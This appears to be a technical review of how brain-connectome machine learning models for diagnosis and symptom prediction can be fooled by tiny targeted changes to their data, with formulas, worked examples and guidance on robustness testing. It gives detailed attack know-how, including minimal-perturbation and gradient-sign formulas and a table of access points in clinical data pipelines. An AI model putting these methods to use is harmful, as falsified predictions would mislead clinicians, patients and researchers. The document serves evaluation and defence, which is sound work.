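# Robustness of brain-connectome machine learning models to subtle data manipulation, and what it means for clinical prediction

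## How a connectome model is built, and where its data can be changed

A connectome is a table of the connection strengths between all pairs of regions in one person's brain. Researchers usually compute it from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Each entry, or edge, in this "functional" connectome measures how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together. A "structural" connectome records the white-matter tracts between regions.

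A connectome-based model is a machine learning model that predicts a diagnosis, a symptom score or a trait from a person's edges. Interest in these models is partly clinical. *The Challenges and Prospects of Brain-based Prediction of Behavior*, a 2023 review by Wu, Li and colleagues, mentions guiding the choice and dose of a treatment, sorting patients into subgroups with different needs, and forecasting children's mental health.

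These models also have a weakness that ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023), the central study of this weakness, altered functional connectomes so slightly that the new versions correlated with the originals at 0.99, yet the changes could raise or lower measured performance to almost any level. The study calls resistance to such changes "trustworthiness". The more general term is robustness, which means how little a model's predictions or measured accuracy change when someone slightly alters its data.

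### From the scanner to 35,778 numbers

Suppose a patient lies in a scanner for ten minutes while it records the whole brain every second or so. This produces a time series for each voxel, or small cube of tissue. In the Human Connectome Project data used in *Effective workflow from multimodal MRI data to model-based prediction* (Jung, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), each session has 1,200 recordings, taken 0.72 seconds apart.

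Much of the variation in those series comes from head movement, breathing, blood flow and scanner drift rather than thought or illness, so the next step is to clean the data. Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*. They correct the images for motion, then use regression to remove slow drifts, the average signals of the cerebrospinal fluid, white matter and whole brain, and 24 motion terms (six measures of head position, their six rates of change, and the squares of all twelve). They also smooth out fluctuations faster than about 0.12 Hz and exclude people whose heads moved more than 0.2 mm per frame on average. In one of their datasets, the Healthy Brain Network of children and adolescents around New York, they excluded 1,387 participants for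 poor images or motion, more than the 1,110 who remained.

An atlas then divides the brain into regions. The one that recurs in robustness research is the Shen atlas, which has 268 regions covering cortex, subcortex and cerebellum. Averaging the voxels inside each region leaves 268 time series, and correlating every pair of them gives a 268 × 268 table of correlations. The last step is the Fisher transform, which replaces each correlation r with

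z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

The Fisher z-transformation barely changes small correlations and stretches large ones (0.2 becomes 0.203, and 0.9 becomes 1.47), so that statistical precision is about the same everywhere on the scale.

The table is symmetric, and its diagonal only compares each region with itself. That leaves 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 distinct edges, so each patient is represented by a list of 35,778 numbers. A somewhat smaller count can be legitimate. *Task-induced brain state manipulation improves prediction of individual traits* dropped nine regions from one dataset and 18 from another because some scans did not cover them, which left 33,411 and 31,125 edges. Atlases with a different number of regions also give different totals.

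Structural connectomes have the same format but are built differently. Adkinson and colleagues used software to trace ten million fibre paths through each person's diffusion MRI scan, then filled each cell of the table with the average strength of the fibres joining two Shen regions.

### The models

Most models in this field are linear. They compute w·x + b, which means they multiply each edge in the list x by its weight in the list w, add up the products and add a constant b. Small alterations matter because their effects can add up across tens of thousands of edges.

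Ridge regression predicts a score, such as a memory test result, using the weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty, countless sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly, because there are far more edges than people. Kernel ridge regression, a related method, predicts a person's score from how similar their connectome is to each connectome in the training set. Barbano and Wassermann (2026), in *BrainPFN*, still describe it as the standard approach and report that no earlier large pretrained brain model had consistently beaten it at predicting behaviour. Their network beats it when labelled data are available from 20 or fewer people.

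Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) predict a class, such as patient or control. Logistic regression converts the weighted sum s into a probability using the curve 1 / (1 + e^−s). The SVM assigns the class based only on whether the sum is positive or negative, and training sets its weights so that the boundary between the two groups has the widest possible margin on either side.

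Connectome-based predictive modelling (CPM) is cruder and very popular. The modeller correlates every edge with the score across the training participants and keeps the edges that pass a threshold. *Brain Functional Connectivity as a Mediator Between Hematological Metrics and Cognitive Decline*, a study of children with the blood disorder beta-thalassaemia, used p < 0.005. The modeller then splits the remaining edges into a positive and a negative set by the sign of their correlation. Summing a person's edges within a set gives one number, "network strength", and a straight line relates that number to the score.

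The edges CPM discards can also carry predictive information. Adkinson and colleagues ranked edges by their correlation with the outcome, split the ranking into ten non-overlapping groups and trained a model on each. For executive function in adolescents, the correlation between predicted and observed scores was 0.33 for the top tenth of edges and 0.31 for the sixth tenth. So the predictive signal is spread thinly across much of the brain, and models trained on quite different sets of edges can perform similarly well.

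Graph neural networks treat the connectome as a network rather than a list. Each region starts with a numerical description, and each layer updates it by mixing in the descriptions of connected regions, weighted by the edges between them. After a few layers, the model pools all the regions into one prediction. Results against simpler models are mixed. In *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome*, a simple graph network classified adult structural connectomes with 85.1% accuracy, 7.5 points above the best model without a graph, but most of the models tested performed poorly on a separate paediatric dataset. *Predicting Cognition from fMRI* (2025) found that a graph network performed best when it combined structural and functional connectomes, though kernel ridge regression was a strong baseline. Wu and colleagues suggest that deep learning often fails to beat simpler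 models because it lacks very large datasets.

### Measuring whether a model works

A model with more weights than training participants can reproduce its training data exactly and still predict poorly for new people, so researchers test it on people it wasn't trained on. In k-fold cross-validation, they split the dataset into k parts, called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. Five and ten folds are common. Adkinson and colleagues repeat the whole procedure 100 times with new random splits, because a single split can give a good result by chance. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses one person per fold. If the model has a setting to tune, such as λ, the tuning needs a separate cross-validation within the training data, as in the nested scheme of Jung and colleagues. Data leakage, in which test information accidentally enters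 training, distorts the measured accuracy.

External validation is stricter than cross-validation because it tests the finished model on people from a separately collected dataset. Cross-validation detects a model that has memorised its training participants, but it cannot detect a false pattern that somebody added to the whole dataset before the split, because the test folds then contain the pattern too.

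The usual measure for diagnoses is classification accuracy, the share of people whom the model puts in the right class. It means little unless compared with the chance level. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* (Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost, 2023) used data from 245 people in four groups, 117 of whom had no diagnosis. A rule that assigned everyone to the no-diagnosis group would be right 47.8% of the time, so the model's 50% accuracy on unaltered data was close to useless. The same rule would have a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, of only 25%.

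For scores, the usual measure is Pearson's correlation between predicted and observed values:

r = cov(predicted, observed) / (σ_predicted × σ_observed).

The correlation between predicted and observed scores runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relation. It doesn't measure bias or errors of scale, so adding ten points to every prediction leaves it unchanged. Many papers therefore also report a coefficient of determination, R² or q², which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observed scores. One of Adkinson and colleagues' models of executive function had a significant correlation of 0.14 but a q² of −0.10, meaning that predicting the average for everybody would have produced smaller errors. Such a model might still rank people usefully, but its output isn't a reliable estimate of a patient's actual score.

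Robustness papers also use r to measure the similarity between an original connectome and its altered copy. In this sense, an r of 0.99 means the change is well hidden, not that the model predicts well.

### The datasets, and the accuracy to expect

The same few collections come up again and again:

- **ABCD**, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study: thousands of children scanned at ages 9 to 10 across 21 sites in the United States.
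- **HCP**, the Human Connectome Project: roughly a thousand healthy adults aged 22 to 37, with long, high-quality scans.
- **PNC**, the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort: people aged 8 to 21 from the Philadelphia area, all imaged on one scanner.
- **SLIM**, the Southwest University Longitudinal Imaging Multimodal dataset: young adults in China.
- **UCLA CNP**, the Consortium for Neuropsychiatric Phenomics: the 245 people above, comprising 117 without a diagnosis, 46 with schizophrenia, 44 with bipolar disorder and 38 with ADHD.
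- **ABIDE**, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange: people with and without autism, pooled from many separate sites. *Building functional connectivity neuromarkers of behavioral self-regulation* names it among the samples to which researchers have applied CPM.

Published correlations run from 0.06 to about 0.9, but Wu and colleagues observe that many of the high ones come from very small samples. They put the usual range in large samples at 0.2 to 0.4. Even a correlation of 0.4, when squared, corresponds to only 16% of the variation between people.

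Newer work supports that range for cognition. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, predicted a general cognition score in HCP at 0.33 with 200 training participants and 14-minute scans. Accuracy rose to 0.45 with 700 participants and the same scan length, and to 0.40 with 200 participants and 58-minute scans. Predictions from structural connectomes are a little less accurate. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* reports 0.13 to 0.26 in UK Biobank participants not used to build the model.

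The range looks too generous for clinical symptoms. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) ran one pipeline, with training and test data kept carefully separate, on three outcomes in a developmental sample. They got 0.80 for age, 0.30 for a reasoning test and 0.01 for attention problems. In ABCD, *Brain functional connectivity predicts depression and anxiety during childhood and adolescence* found a statistically significant but tiny correlation of 0.058 with later symptoms. Of the measures Ooi and colleagues examined, 30 of 59 in HCP and 14 of 37 in ABCD never got above 0.1. Recruitment may partly explain this. *Comparing and scaling fMRI features for brain-behavior prediction* could predict cognition, age and sex in HCP but not mental health, and notes that HCP excluded people with psychiatric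 disorders, which leaves little variation to predict. The outcomes that matter most to a clinic are the ones where real performance is lowest and a false improvement could be largest.

### Who can change the data, and to what end

Three relevant kinds of manipulation differ in what the attacker alters. In an adversarial noise attack, which security researchers call an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a small perturbation, computed from the model, to new data so that the prediction is wrong. In an enhancement attack, somebody makes small changes to an entire dataset, both training and test data, so that prediction looks better than it is. In data poisoning, the attacker alters part of the training data so that the resulting model makes wrong predictions, sometimes only on inputs that contain a planted pattern (a backdoor).

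An attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which way to change each edge. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and has to work from the model's outputs or from a substitute trained on similar data. Wu and colleagues see a conflict with open science, since publishing a model's parameters gives attackers the information they need. Keeping the parameters secret may not give much protection, though, since perturbations designed for one type of model generally work on others, according to Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost. Enhancement doesn't require illicit access to this information, because the person doing it typically owns the data, knows every label and chooses the model.

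| Point on the path | Who has access | Matching threat |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner output | Scanner operators, hospital imaging and IT staff, the study team | Adversarial noise in one patient's scan; enhancement across a whole study |
| Processed connectomes | The research team that computed them | Enhancement |
| Shared repository | The team that uploads the data, the repository's administrators, anyone who re-releases a copy | Enhancement; poisoning of models that others train on the data |
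| One site's contribution | Staff at that site | Poisoning, including backdoors |
| Input of a deployed model | Clinic staff, the software vendor, an intruder on the network | Adversarial noise |

The evidence is much firmer for some rows than for others. Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost altered processed connectomes, and they caution that changes made earlier, in the raw fMRI data, may be less effective. This is plausible because the raw data go through regression, filtering and averaging over voxels before the edges are computed. For now, processed connectomes are the known weak point. They are also convenient to share because they are far smaller than raw scans and ready for a model.

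Sharing data and code does not solve the problem by itself. If a team enhances its connectomes and then uploads them with the genuine analysis code, anyone who reruns the code will reproduce the false result. A provenance record, a verifiable log of where data came from and every change made to them, helps only if it starts before the manipulation. Large public datasets have some protection because many groups use the same source. The code record of *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* links to an official repository for each of ABCD, HCP, PNC and SLIM, so a sceptic can go back to the source data. A small clinical dataset from a single laboratory usually has no second copy to check against.

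Researchers can also crudely enhance a model's apparent performance without altering edges, by retroactively keeping only the participants whom the model predicts well, as Wu and colleagues describe. When ordinary quality control can remove more people than it keeps, as in the Healthy Brain Network sample, a few extra exclusions would be hard to notice unless researchers report their criteria faithfully.

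An attacker at a single site sees and controls less. If ABCD's 21 sites contributed equally, each would supply just under 5% of the participants. A site's staff would normally have no say in how others train models on the pooled data, but they control both the scans and the labels of their own participants before anyone else has looked at the data.

The threat to deployed models is the most hypothetical because so few models are deployed. In 2023 Wu and colleagues called practical applications far-fetched and knew of no enhancement or adversarial attack that had taken place in the field. But *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* expects algorithms in radiology to help decide diagnoses, reimbursements and insurance, and each of those decisions gives somebody a financial reason to want a different result.

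## Why a very small change can reverse a prediction

To change a linear model's diagnosis, an attacker has to move the score f(x) = w·x + b across zero. The attacker can spread the necessary change across all 35,778 edges, so no single edge has to change by much.

### The shortest change that flips a linear model

Call the perturbation δ. Adding it to a connectome x gives

f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ = f(x) + ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

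where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight list (the square root of the sum of its squares), ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, and θ is the angle between them. For a given length, the score falls fastest when δ points directly against w. Reaching zero then takes a length of |f(x)| / ‖w‖, and anything slightly longer flips the decision. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the whole perturbation in one line:

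δ* = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

Each edge moves in proportion to its weight, so edges that the model ignores stay as they were.

If an attacker limits the change to any one edge to at most ε, the best attack moves every edge by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this attack to argue that even a simple linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs, because many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score.

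The changes from random noise mostly cancel, because about half raise the score and half lower it. In p dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically about 1/√p, so a targeted perturbation moves the score about √p times as far as a random one of equal length. For 35,778 edges, that is about 189 times as far.

Attackers with only partial control over the data can still reverse a prediction with a relatively small change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that an attacker limited to combinations of m randomly chosen directions, in data with p dimensions, needs a perturbation about √(p/m) times the size of the smallest one that reverses the prediction. If m is 1% of p, or 358 directions for a connectome, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times that minimum.

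Stability under random noise is therefore poor evidence of robustness to targeted changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, and targeted changes fooled them 86% to 90% of the time, compared with 89% for networks trained without noise. Training on targeted changes instead reduced this to 18%.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a model gives a patient a score of f(x) = 1, its weights have length ‖w‖ = 0.5, and the edge values within the patient's connectome have a standard deviation of 0.25. The smallest change that flips the prediction has length 1 / 0.5 = 2. Spread across the connectome's 35,778 edges, this is a typical change of 2 / √35,778, or about 0.011 per edge, which is roughly 4% of the standard deviation.

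| Change to the connectome | Length | Typical change per edge | Correlation with original | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, just enough to reach the boundary | 2 | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Random, same length | 2 | 0.011 | 0.999 | about 0.995 or 1.005 |
| Targeted, as large as r = 0.99 allows | 6.7 | 0.036 | 0.99 | −2.4 |
| Random, same length | 6.7 | 0.036 | 0.99 | about 0.98 or 1.02 |
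| Random, large enough to move the score by 1 | 378 | 2.0 | 0.12 | about 0 or 2 |

If this were a logistic regression, the targeted change at r = 0.99 would lower the patient's predicted probability of having the diagnosis from 73% to 9%. Random noise strong enough to move the score by even one point would make the connectome unrecognisable, and half the time it would raise the score instead of lowering it.

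### Why a correlation of 0.99 guarantees so little

The correlation of 0.99 in *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* sounds like near-identity, but the arithmetic is more permissive than it looks. Let s be the standard deviation of the original edge values and τ that of the changes. If the changes are uncorrelated with the original values, the altered connectome has a standard deviation of √(s² + τ²), and

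r = 1 / √(1 + τ²/s²).

Setting r = 0.99 gives τ/s = 0.14, so every edge can change by about 14% of the standard deviation. That is more than three times the change needed to flip the prediction in the example. The formula squares this ratio, so a 14% change lowers the correlation by only 0.01.

Shifting or rescaling all edges together also has no effect on correlation. Halving every edge, for example, leaves r at exactly 1 but halves w·x. Correlation also doesn't show how a change is distributed across edges. Instead of moving every edge by 0.036, a change of the same overall size could move 100 edges by 0.67 each, nearly three standard deviations, and r would still be 0.99.

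It is also doubtful that s is a good standard for judging the size of a change. It measures how much edges differ from one another within a single brain, and much of that pattern is common to everybody. A model learns from differences between people, which are smaller, so a change that looks slight relative to s may be substantial relative to those differences.

### What the calculation assumes

The derivation assumes that the attacker knows w and can set every edge freely. Real correlations constrain one another (if region A closely tracks B, and B closely tracks C, then A and C can't be strongly negatively correlated), so some perturbations create a table that no scan could have produced. Someone who can alter only the time series has even less freedom, because changing one region's series shifts up to 267 edges at once.

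Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a large number of inputs does not by itself explain the weakness. As the number of inputs grows, the effect of the perturbation grows, but so does the original score w·x, and the ratio between them can stay the same. When they enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, fooling a linear SVM still took almost the same change per pixel. They also built two artificial classes of images, one with the right half black and the other with the right half white. The SVM separating these classes did not have the weakness, because crossing its boundary required visibly turning black into white.

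This objection seems right, and it means that a finer atlas would not by itself make a connectome model more fragile. It doesn't change the gap between random and targeted changes, but it does correct the explanation of why the targeted change is small compared with the data. In the example, the patient's point is 2 units from the boundary, while the vector of edge values, measured from their mean, is about 47 units long. Distances like that are plausible for connectomes because the diagnostic signal is weak, and nothing in a connectome separates patients from controls as clearly as black from white.

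**Correlated edges.** The formula for the shortest flip holds however strongly edges correlate across people. The comparison with noise does not, because natural variation is far from random in direction. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's the Geometry, Not the Model*, measured this with the effective rank,

ER = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of the variation between people that lies along the i-th principal component. If the variation were equal along k directions and zero elsewhere, ER would be k. They got 63 for HCP, 109 for ABIDE and 174 for ADHD-200, a collection of scans of people with and without ADHD, although the connectomes had 30,135, 6,670 and 6,670 edges respectively. These are not fixed properties of the brain, since the effective rank depends on sample size: with 20 people from each ABIDE site, it was about 13 per site.

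If ordinary scan noise is spread evenly over 63 to 174 directions and the model's weights lie among them, the targeted change would shift the prediction only about 8 to 13 times (√63 to √174) as much as noise of the same size, rather than 189 times. This rough estimate suggests that real measurement noise can shift predictions much more than artificial noise that treats every edge independently.

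Low effective rank also leaves many directions in which real connectomes barely vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows why such directions make a neural network vulnerable to manipulation. If the training data occupy only some directions, the components of the first-layer weights in the other directions keep their random starting values throughout training. The network therefore responds to changes that carry no information about the outcome. Starting with smaller weights or penalising large ones reduces the effect.

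Ridge regression gives zero weight to any direction absent from the training data, but it can still rely heavily on directions in which the data barely vary. Its weight along a component with spread d is proportional to d / (d² + λ), where λ is the regularisation strength. When λ is tiny, a component with a tenth of the spread can therefore get ten times the weight for the same association with the outcome. Tanay and Griffin describe the same effect in classifiers as a tilted boundary. Tilting barely reduces accuracy on ordinary data but brings the boundary much closer to every point. With stronger regularisation, their SVM moved towards assigning each case to the class with the nearer average, and it became less vulnerable to small changes.

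Regularisation makes a classifier more robust by changing the direction of w, not by shrinking it. Halving both w and b halves the score and ‖w‖, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. Smaller weights do make a model that predicts a symptom score more robust, because a perturbation of length L can shift its prediction by up to L‖w‖ points.

The UCLA dataset has 146 times as many edges as people (245), so the estimated weights contain a lot of noise. This noise lengthens w without helping to separate new patients from controls. If the noise were as long as the useful part of w and at right angles to it, ‖w‖ would be √2 times larger and the average distance to the boundary about 29% smaller. More participants would reduce this loss but couldn't strengthen a weak signal, so even a perfectly estimated model could have a boundary close to most patients.

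### Neural networks

A neural network has no single list of weights, but it has a gradient, ∇f(x), which gives the slope of the score with respect to each edge for one particular person. For small changes,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ,

so the gradient takes the place of w. The approximation gets worse as δ grows. The DeepFool method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deals with this by taking the shortest step that would flip the linear approximation, recomputing the gradient at the new point, and repeating until the decision changes. On most of the image networks they tested, the resulting perturbations were at least five times shorter than those from a single step along the gradient's signs. Relative to the length of the input, they averaged 20% for a small network reading digits and 0.2% for GoogLeNet, a large network classifying photographs. The weakness therefore varies enormously between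 models and tasks, and figures from photographs don't carry over to connectomes.

Researchers disagree about how linear neural networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, which undermines the explanation but not the attack itself. DeepFool does not always find the smallest change that flips a prediction. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that its perturbations often do not meet the decision boundary at a right angle, which the smallest perturbation must do. A failed search for a small perturbation is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust. The √p advantage over random noise is better supported, because Fawzi and colleagues proved that it extends to nonlinear classifiers as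 long as the decision boundary curves only slightly.

### Why a change made for one model works on another

Suppose a black-box attacker trains a substitute with weights v. A perturbation of length L along v moves the target's score by

L ‖w‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between v and w. If the two models agree perfectly, the attacker loses nothing. If the cosine is 0.3, the perturbation has to be about three times longer than the minimum, which is still 57 times more efficient than random noise over 35,778 edges. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general version, in which the models' gradients replace v and w. They found that transfer also depends on how stable the substitute is. A simple, well-regularised substitute tends to work better than a complex one, whose gradient may reflect quirks of its own training sample.

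The models agree on wrong answers because they learn the same task from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by altering images of digits to fool a deep network, then giving the same images to simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong digit 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the deep network and a much less linear model.

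Connectome models fit the same account. Rosenblatt and colleagues saw transfer in every direction between an SVM, a logistic regression and a small neural network, so to favour one model over another they had to remove the part of its gradient that lay along the other's:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂.

Even then, the second model's accuracy usually rose somewhat.

An attack may transfer less well when the attacker's data come from another hospital. Fan and colleagues compared the ten leading directions of variation at 16 ABIDE sites, using a measure that equals 1 when two sets of directions are identical. The average overlap was 0.195, far above the 0.0015 expected by chance but also far below 1. Ordinary predictions transferred better between sites with more overlap. The study didn't test attacks, so their weaker transfer is only an inference.

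Training a model to resist attack can also make it more useful for attacking other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image models and found that perturbations transferred more effectively when they were made using models trained to resist adversarial examples. If the same is true of connectome models, publishing a model trained this way could help people attack others.

### Better ways to state the size of a change

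The most natural benchmark for the size of a perturbation is the difference between two scans of the same person. If two unaltered scans differ by a length of 20, a perturbation of length 2 is well within normal variation, whereas one of length 40 would be suspicious even if the altered connectome still correlated highly with the original. The two scans should have the same duration and processing, since both affect reliability. *Connectome fingerprinting*, discussed in *Uncovering differential identifiability in network properties of human brain functional connectomes*, offers a related check by testing whether the altered connectome still matches the same person's other scan. Passing this check wouldn't prove much, however, because matching methods also commonly rely on correlation.

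The software that computes brain networks also adds variation. *Numerical uncertainty in analytical pipelines lead to impactful variability in brain networks* introduced tiny numerical errors into this software, then used the resulting networks to classify people by body mass index. Accuracy ranged from 0.520 to 0.716 with no attacker involved. A perturbation smaller than this numerical noise would be very hard to detect by size alone.

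The typical and largest changes per edge are also worth reporting, with each change divided by that edge's standard deviation across people. These measures can reveal large changes in a few edges, which a correlation across the whole connectome can hide.

Neither comparison shows whether a change points in a direction that affects the model's score. To show this, researchers can report the change in score, w·δ, divided by the standard deviation of scores among people outside the training set. For a neural network, the actual change in output replaces w·δ. If scores in the worked example had a standard deviation of 1, this ratio would be 1 for the targeted change of length 2 and about 0.005 for the random one.

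Fan and colleagues found that two changes of the same size to real connectomes can affect a classifier differently, depending on their direction. At the six largest ABIDE sites, they trained a classifier on half the participants and rotated the other half's data in one of two ways, each of which moved the connectomes by the same distance, 6.82. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient above a random control (0.5 is chance). Rotating the direction that separated patients from controls lowered AUROC from about 0.63 to 0.53, while rotating a direction unrelated to diagnosis lowered it by 0.003. A measure based on distance alone would miss this difference. However, six sites make a small sample, and one of the two significance tests fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.063).

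## Testing a trained model with altered connectomes

A robustness test measures how quickly a trained model's accuracy falls as targeted changes to its test data get larger, and compares this with the effect of random changes of the same size. It needs no new participants, and for a linear model it takes only a few lines of code. Designing the test well is harder, because most design mistakes make a fragile model look robust.

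### Fixing the model and choosing the attacker

The tester first fixes every step between the connectome and the prediction: the selected edges, any rescaling, the weights and the cut-off for a diagnosis. Under cross-validation each fold has its own model, so the tester alters each person's connectome using the model that was not trained on that person. Retraining on the altered data would test for data poisoning instead.

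The tester must next decide what the attacker knows. A white-box test should come first because it gives the worst case. Wu and colleagues suggest that a clinic could hide its model's current parameters by continuing to train the model on new patients while sharing only the original version. This seems unlikely to help much, because an attacker could use the published version as a close substitute for the private one.

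For a black-box test, the tester trains a substitute model on different participants, computes perturbations against it and applies them to the real model's inputs. The choice of substitute can change the conclusion. Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, trained seven networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in MRI images, then attacked each with images altered to fool the others. One network, Dilation3, lost only 6 to 11 points of accuracy to images made with the BrainNeXt family of networks. It lost about 32 points to images made with BrainNet, which has a more similar design, when Dilation3 and BrainNet had both trained on reduced-size images. Testing with BrainNeXt alone would have made Dilation3 look fairly robust. A black-box test should therefore use several substitutes, including one of the same type as the real model.

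### Computing the perturbation

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the general form of the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on linear models:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here L is the model's error (its "loss") on connectome x when the true answer is y. In connectome-based predictive modelling with one combined network strength, every selected edge changes by ε and the others don't change. To limit the overall length of the change instead, the tester uses x′ = x + ε∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖.

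For a linear model with two classes, this single step is already the best possible attack, but a neural network needs an iterated version called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within ε of the original and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))],

where α is the step size and Π moves any edge that has gone more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Deem and colleagues tried both α = ε/4 and α = ε divided by the number of steps. The second choice has a drawback, since all the steps together can move an edge by only ε, while an edge that starts at the wrong end of its range has 2ε to travel.

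Gradient-based attacks can fail because of the function whose gradient they follow. The usual SVM loss is zero for anyone the model classifies correctly and places outside the margin, so its gradient is zero too. The attack then changes nothing, and the model appears perfectly robust. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks* that overconfident neural networks have a similar problem, because the gradient of a predicted probability almost vanishes when the probability is very close to 0 or 1. Using the gradient of the raw score, which is w·x + b for a linear model, avoids both problems.

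The attack should also push the model's output away from the true diagnosis. If it pushes away from the model's original prediction instead, it corrects the people the model had misclassified, and the accuracy of a two-class model that starts at 70% can't fall below 30%.

Models that predict a symptom score have no decision boundary, so the tester can instead report how many points a perturbation of a given size adds or subtracts. The correlation between predicted and observed scores needs more care because it doesn't change when all predictions shift by the same amount. To reduce it, the attack has to lower the predictions for people with high scores and raise them for people with low scores.

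### Keeping the altered connectome possible

The gradient is computed as if each edge could change independently, but a correlation matrix must be symmetric, with ones on the diagonal. It also can't have a negative eigenvalue, because each eigenvalue is the variance of a weighted combination of the regions' signals. So the tester should alter the 35,778 distinct edges, copy them into the other half of the matrix, reverse the Fisher transform and check the eigenvalues.

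*Learning Robust Hierarchical Patterns of Human Brain across Many fMRI Studies* (2021) uses a perturbation that always passes this check. It adds the same positive constant c to every entry, then rescales the table so that the diagonal returns to 1, which turns a correlation r into (r + c) / (1 + c). The result is always valid because it is a weighted average of two valid correlation tables, the original and one filled with 1s. However, the shift is uniform, so it is hardly a targeted attack.

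For a targeted change, the tester can use Weyl's inequality, which guarantees that the connectome's smallest eigenvalue falls by no more than the change's largest eigenvalue in absolute value. In the earlier worked example, the change that brought the patient to the decision boundary had a length of 2. In a 268 × 268 table, such a change has an eigenvalue with an absolute value of at least about 0.17, so the inequality cannot rule out a negative eigenvalue if the connectome's smallest eigenvalue is below that. Short scans are the hardest case because, when a scan has fewer usable time points than the atlas has regions, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and almost any unconstrained change will make one negative.

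When the check fails, the tester can set the negative eigenvalues to zero, rescale the diagonal to 1 and run the model again. If the prediction returns to its original value, the attack depended on a connectome that no scan could produce.

### Random noise and the accuracy curve

Testing at a single perturbation size reveals little, because a model can look robust just below the size at which its accuracy collapses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against perturbation size, up to the size at which accuracy reaches zero. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also treats this curve as the main tool for evaluation, but adds that attacks only estimate it. Any error in the estimate overstates robustness, because a better attack might have fooled the model with a smaller change.

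Linear classifiers are an exception, because the exact curve is available when the limit is on overall length. Accuracy at size ε is the share of people for whom

y · f(x) / ‖w‖ > ε,

where y is +1 for patients and −1 for controls. The left side is a person's distance from the boundary, and it is negative if the model is already wrong.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 70% accuracy and these distances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Their mean is then 1.05, and accuracy under attack is Φ((1.05 − ε) / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this accuracy with accuracy under two kinds of random noise. One changes each edge independently. The other varies along only 100 directions, which is closer to how real connectomes vary, with the model's weights spread evenly among those directions.

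| Length of change | Typical change per edge | Accuracy, targeted | Accuracy, independent noise | Accuracy, noise along 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 51% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.011 | 32% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.021 | 7% | 70% | 70% |
| 6.7 | 0.035 | 0.2% | 70% | 69% |
| 20 | 0.106 | 0% | 70% | 64% |

In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.99 allowed a change of length 6.7 at most. Here, a manipulation of that length leaves almost nobody correctly classified, while either kind of noise of the same length has almost no effect.

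The formula also shows that smaller changes are enough to reduce a less accurate model to 50% accuracy. This model falls to 50% when targeted changes reach a length of 1.05, whereas a model with 95% accuracy and the same spread of distances would do so at 3.3. A plot that compares two models should therefore include their accuracy on unaltered data.

The clearest experimental example of the random control uses brain images rather than connectomes. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour, glioma and meningioma, in three-dimensional MRI scans. They then altered the scans using FGSM at three sizes, measured in standard deviations of image intensity, and, as a control, made changes of the same sizes in random directions.

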